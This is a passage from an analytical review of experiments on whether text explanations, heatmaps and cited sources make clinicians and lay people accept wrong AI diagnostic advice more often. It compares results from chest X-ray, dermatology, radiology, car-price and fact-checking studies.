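Participants never read an X-ray without AI advice, so the study can't show whether the AI improved or worsened their readings. Those who accepted a false suggestion may have been persuaded by the AI, or they may have made the same mistake alone. The study can still compare kinds of explanation, because the images rotated between conditions.

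Because the AI suggested a single finding per image and never said that one was absent, accepting its advice and reporting an abnormality were the same answer. Text might therefore have made participants trust the AI more or simply made them readier to say that something was there. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two situations apart from a general tendency to say yes:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

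$H$ is the share of right advice that participants accepted, $F$ is the share of wrong advice they accepted, and $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve. A higher $d'$ means participants were better at telling right advice from wrong, and a lower $c$ means they were more inclined to accept advice of either kind. With the reported accuracies, these formulas give $d' \approx 0.57$ and $c \approx -0.37$ for text explanations. In the other conditions, $d'$ is about 0.65 to 0.7 and $c$ is about -0.24 to -0.28. Text differs from the average of the others by roughly three standard errors in $c$ but only about one and a half in $d'$. So the evidence that text made participants accept advice more often is stronger than the evidence that it made them worse at recognising errors.

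An experiment in which the AI sometimes marked a finding as absent could distinguish between the two interpretations. Participants who see text explanations should miss more real findings if the text increases their trust in the AI, but not if it only makes them more willing to report a finding.

The results may also not apply to practising radiologists, whom the study excluded, or to hospital doctors who can consult earlier scans and other records. Clinicians who use the same system for months, rather than for an hour, could learn which explanations to distrust, or they could stop reading them.

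When 30% of suggestions are wrong, people have a reason to stay alert, and they might miss the rarer errors of a better product more easily. Kayser's selection of cases also changed the mix of explanations, so the study can't be used to estimate how often a deployed system would produce misleading ones.

Finally, the text explanations were single sentences from a small model trained to imitate radiology reports. The AI assistants of 2026 can write several paragraphs, compare possible diagnoses and answer follow-up questions, which could make wrong advice either easier to catch or more persuasive. The format of an explanation may also matter. To test this, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had radiologists review cases with explanations in several formats in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*.

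## What other experiments found

A search of preprints in late 2026 found no direct replication of "Fool Me Once?", though it would have missed one that appeared only in a medical journal. Two later experiments compare text explanations with heatmaps. Others compare text explanations with an AI answer given without an explanation, or test image explanations alone, so they provide only indirect evidence.

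### Text against heatmaps

The better of the two direct comparisons used skin photographs. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025; later version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma from harmless moles. Each participant judged 12 photographs, and the AI classified 10 of them correctly. One group saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The others also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a text explanation that OpenAI's GPT-4V wrote to justify the prediction.

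When the AI was wrong, participants' accuracy fell below their unaided level by 21.1 percentage points with text, 17.0 with similar images, 15.3 with heatmaps and 14.6 with the bare prediction. Because there were only two possible answers, each point of lost accuracy was a point of extra agreement with the wrong advice. In the statistical model, text reduced accuracy by an estimated 4.8 points more than the bare prediction did (p = .035). The gap between text and heatmaps was 5.8 points, close to the 6.2 points in the chest X-ray study, but Xu and colleagues report no significance test for it in their main text.

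The two experiments also had similar results for poor explanations. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, text improved participants' accuracy by 11.7 points more than heatmaps did (p = .002). Kayser and colleagues saw the same pattern in their "confusing" cases. Participants in both studies seem to have noticed poor heatmaps more readily than poor text.

GPT-4V rarely invented signs of disease. More often, it cited diagnostic criteria that were only partly present or hard to judge. In one case, the AI mistook an atypical but benign mole for melanoma, and the text explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. This explanation resembles the misleading ones in the chest X-ray study.

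Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who had to name skin diseases in their own words. Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with it, and the researchers conclude that physicians resist the AI's errors. I don't think the data can support this. Without the AI, the physicians' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would also have overrelied on it without becoming less accurate.

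The other direct comparison suggests the opposite, but it is much weaker evidence. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, showed 33 physicians and medical students chest X-rays with eight kinds of explanation, including heatmaps, written reports and combinations of images and text. Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses. But participants saw only one right and one wrong diagnosis per kind of explanation, so a single difficult X-ray could have made heatmaps look harmful. Wagner and Schlippe report no significance test for this result.

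Some of their text also served a different purpose from the sentences in the original study, which were generated to support the AI's suggestion. In one example, the AI diagnosis "atelectasis" appears above a report that describes a small pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and otherwise clear lungs. A doctor who reads this report has good reason to doubt the diagnosis.

### Text against a bare answer

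An experiment by Spitzer and colleagues with 101 US radiologists produced the result that seems hardest to reconcile with "Fool Me Once?" The radiologists reviewed 20 cases, each with a short patient description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice as a plain answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the steps were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI (p = .001) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain answer (p = .040).

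Spitzer and colleagues think the steps helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors, but their figures give little support for this when compared with those for the plain answer. Radiologists adopted wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time when they saw the steps. When they saw the plain answer, which sometimes included a very brief explanation, they did so 25.0% of the time if its content was otherwise correct and 30.6% if it was not. The steps did better than the plain answer mainly when GPT-4 was right.

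GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75% for the plain answer). The advantage of the steps remained significant after the researchers adjusted for this difference in accuracy (p = .016). It was not significant when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, though this removed the cases where the advice differed most.

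The list of five diagnoses had a much worse effect. When its top suggestion was wrong, radiologists adopted it 63.3% of the time if the explanation was correct and 80.0% if it was not. The lists averaged 209 words and the step-by-step answers 189, so length can't explain the difference. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of options looks complete, which discourages doctors from thinking of others. But GPT-4 got different cases wrong in each format, and only four to seven in each, so some of the difference may come from the cases themselves.

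Two experiments outside medicine found no significant increase in overreliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Text explanations raised agreement with correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% (p = .007). Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without text and 37.7% with it (p = .515).

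This result does not show that text is harmless. We converted the reported confidence interval and found that the data are compatible with anything from roughly a 9-point fall in overriding to a 4-point rise, a range that includes the effect in the chest X-ray study. Mishra and colleagues also found that the effect of text on agreement did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, and they caution that the explanations did not help people tell right advice from wrong.

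In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online workers to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. The AI was wrong about half of the eight claims. Participants used its wrong verdicts 35.5% of the time when they saw no explanation, 39.5% when they saw text defending the verdict, and 32.1% when they saw text explaining why the AI was more or less certain. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which reports the same experiment, tests overreliance directly and finds no significant difference between the three groups (p = .307).

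These results conflict less than their p-values suggest. The next table shows how much more often people accepted wrong advice when they saw text than when they saw a bare answer:

| Experiment | Participants and task | Change with text |
|---|---|---|
| Kayser and colleagues | 85 doctors and medical students, chest X-rays | about +7 points (p < .1) |
| Xu and colleagues | 623 lay people, moles | +6.5 points (+4.8 in the fitted model, p = .035) |
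| Warren and colleagues, text defending the verdict | 208 online workers, factual claims | +4.0 points (not significant) |
| Warren and colleagues, text explaining uncertainty | same experiment | −3.4 points (not significant) |
| Mishra and colleagues | 240 lay people, car prices | +2.3 points (not significant) |
| Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step text | 101 radiologists, CT and MRI cases | 0 to +5 points (no test reported) |

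Text that argues for the AI's answer never clearly reduced overreliance, and most of the estimates were small increases. The tasks differ too much to average the results, but all of them are consistent with an increase of a few points. Only text about the AI's uncertainty was followed by less overreliance, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

### When the evidence looks supportive

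A study of source citations found a far larger difference. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians first answered multiple-choice dermatology questions alone. They then saw the AI's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could revise their own answers. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

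When physicians were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 76.9% of the time if they thought at least one passage supported it, and 34.0% of the time otherwise. When physicians were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases (92.0%) if they thought no passage supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) if they thought at least one did.

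The second comparison involves only 48 decisions, although chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The bigger problem is that cause and effect are unclear, because Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive and unsupportive passages at random, and physicians rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer. Physicians already inclined to accept the answer may have judged its sources more generously. The study also had no group that saw the AI's answer without citations, so it can't show that citations increased overreliance on average.

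The AI in this study selected an answer without giving a written reason, so the result is not direct evidence about text explanations. It somewhat supports the idea that true observations led the chest X-ray participants to accept false conclusions, because a textbook passage, like those observations, can be accurate and about the right disease without establishing the answer.

### Are heatmaps safer?

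Heatmaps look safer than text explanations in the two larger direct comparisons, but neither study shows that they are safer than no explanation. In the chest X-ray experiment, participants caught about as many errors with a saliency map as with no explanation. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, lay people did slightly worse with a heatmap than with the prediction alone (a loss of 15.3 points compared with 14.6).

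Earlier studies of image explanations also had discouraging results. In 2023, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested 457 clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, using some AI models that they had deliberately biased. The biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and image explanations did not significantly reduce this effect. The study did not test text explanations.

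Prinster and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of explanation for chest X-ray advice among 220 physicians. Local explanations pointed to features of the patient's X-ray, while global ones referred to typical examples of a disease. According to the summary in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), local explanations made radiologists more accurate and more receptive to the AI, largely without their noticing the influence. Greater receptiveness is useful only when the advice is right, and Chanda and colleagues cite evidence, possibly from the same experiment, that heatmaps made radiologists defer faster to both correct and incorrect diagnoses.

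Explanations can still raise average accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists reached a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless lesions) of 79.9% with plain AI advice and 82.7% with explanations (p = .013). With explanations, 34 of them improved and 20 got worse. Because the experiment compared explanations with plain advice, it can't show whether text or images are safer. The average gain also doesn't show that the dermatologists caught more of the AI's errors.

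The idea that people can check a heatmap and a sentence against each other is also largely untested, and the car-price experiment gives some reason to doubt it. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants one verdict based on the car's photographs and another based on its specifications, alongside the overall advice. When the two verdicts agreed, participants who saw them overrode wrong advice 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who didn't. Seeing the verdicts made almost no difference when they disagreed (46.2% against 46.7%).

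The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement was no sign of accuracy. Participants still treated agreement as confirmation, and they made no use of disagreement. Doctors may handle X-rays differently, and a heatmap and a sentence are not two verdicts. But if doctors react in the same way, a sentence and a heatmap that both point to the same irrelevant opacity could be more persuasive than either alone.

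### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different outcomes, and average accuracy can rise while overreliance gets worse. Xu and colleagues found both effects in the same people. Text harmed accuracy the most when the AI was wrong, but it also produced the largest overall improvement among lay people (7.7 points, against 5.5 for heatmaps) because the AI was right 83% of the time. By the break-even calculation used earlier for the chest X-ray study, text would have improved accuracy more than heatmaps in their experiment at any AI accuracy above about 60%.

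The same reasoning applies to the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so they could improve their accuracy by following it more closely. Participants in the chest X-ray study were already almost as accurate as the AI, so they had much less to gain from agreeing with it more often.

AI accuracy does not explain the differences in overreliance. The estimated harm was largest in experiments with AIs that were right 70% and 83% of the time, and smaller in those with AIs that were right 50%, 75% and 80% of the time. The evidence people could check probably matters more. Warren and colleagues let every participant open the documents behind the AI's verdict, and only three of the 208 never opened one. Text explanations reduced how often participants opened all the documents, from 83% of the time without an explanation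 to between 55% and 57%. Enough participants may still have checked to prevent a large increase in overreliance. Doctors can also see the X-ray behind the AI's advice, but they can only check the advice against it if they are able to read the X-ray.

Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* describes a 2023 experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and gave experts no significant benefit. But experience does not reliably protect clinicians from wrong advice. In Chanda and colleagues' study, apparent support for wrong answers was associated with many harmful changes of mind, even though most of the physicians had practised for at least four years after their residency.

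The wording of the text could also matter. The chest X-ray explanations were single sentences, often hedged, while Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone. Text did similar harm in both experiments, so a confident tone is unlikely to be the whole explanation. None of the experiments here tested this directly by giving people the same reasons in hedged and confident versions.

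The chest X-ray participants saw the advice before answering, and this timing may matter too. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned people to answer before or after seeing the AI's advice and found no significant difference in final accuracy. Among physicians who saw text explanations, however, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's advice first, a larger increase than for any other kind of explanation. With 153 physicians spread over eight conditions, this amounts to about four people. Answering first doesn't guarantee independence either, since physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had already committed to the correct answers they later abandoned.
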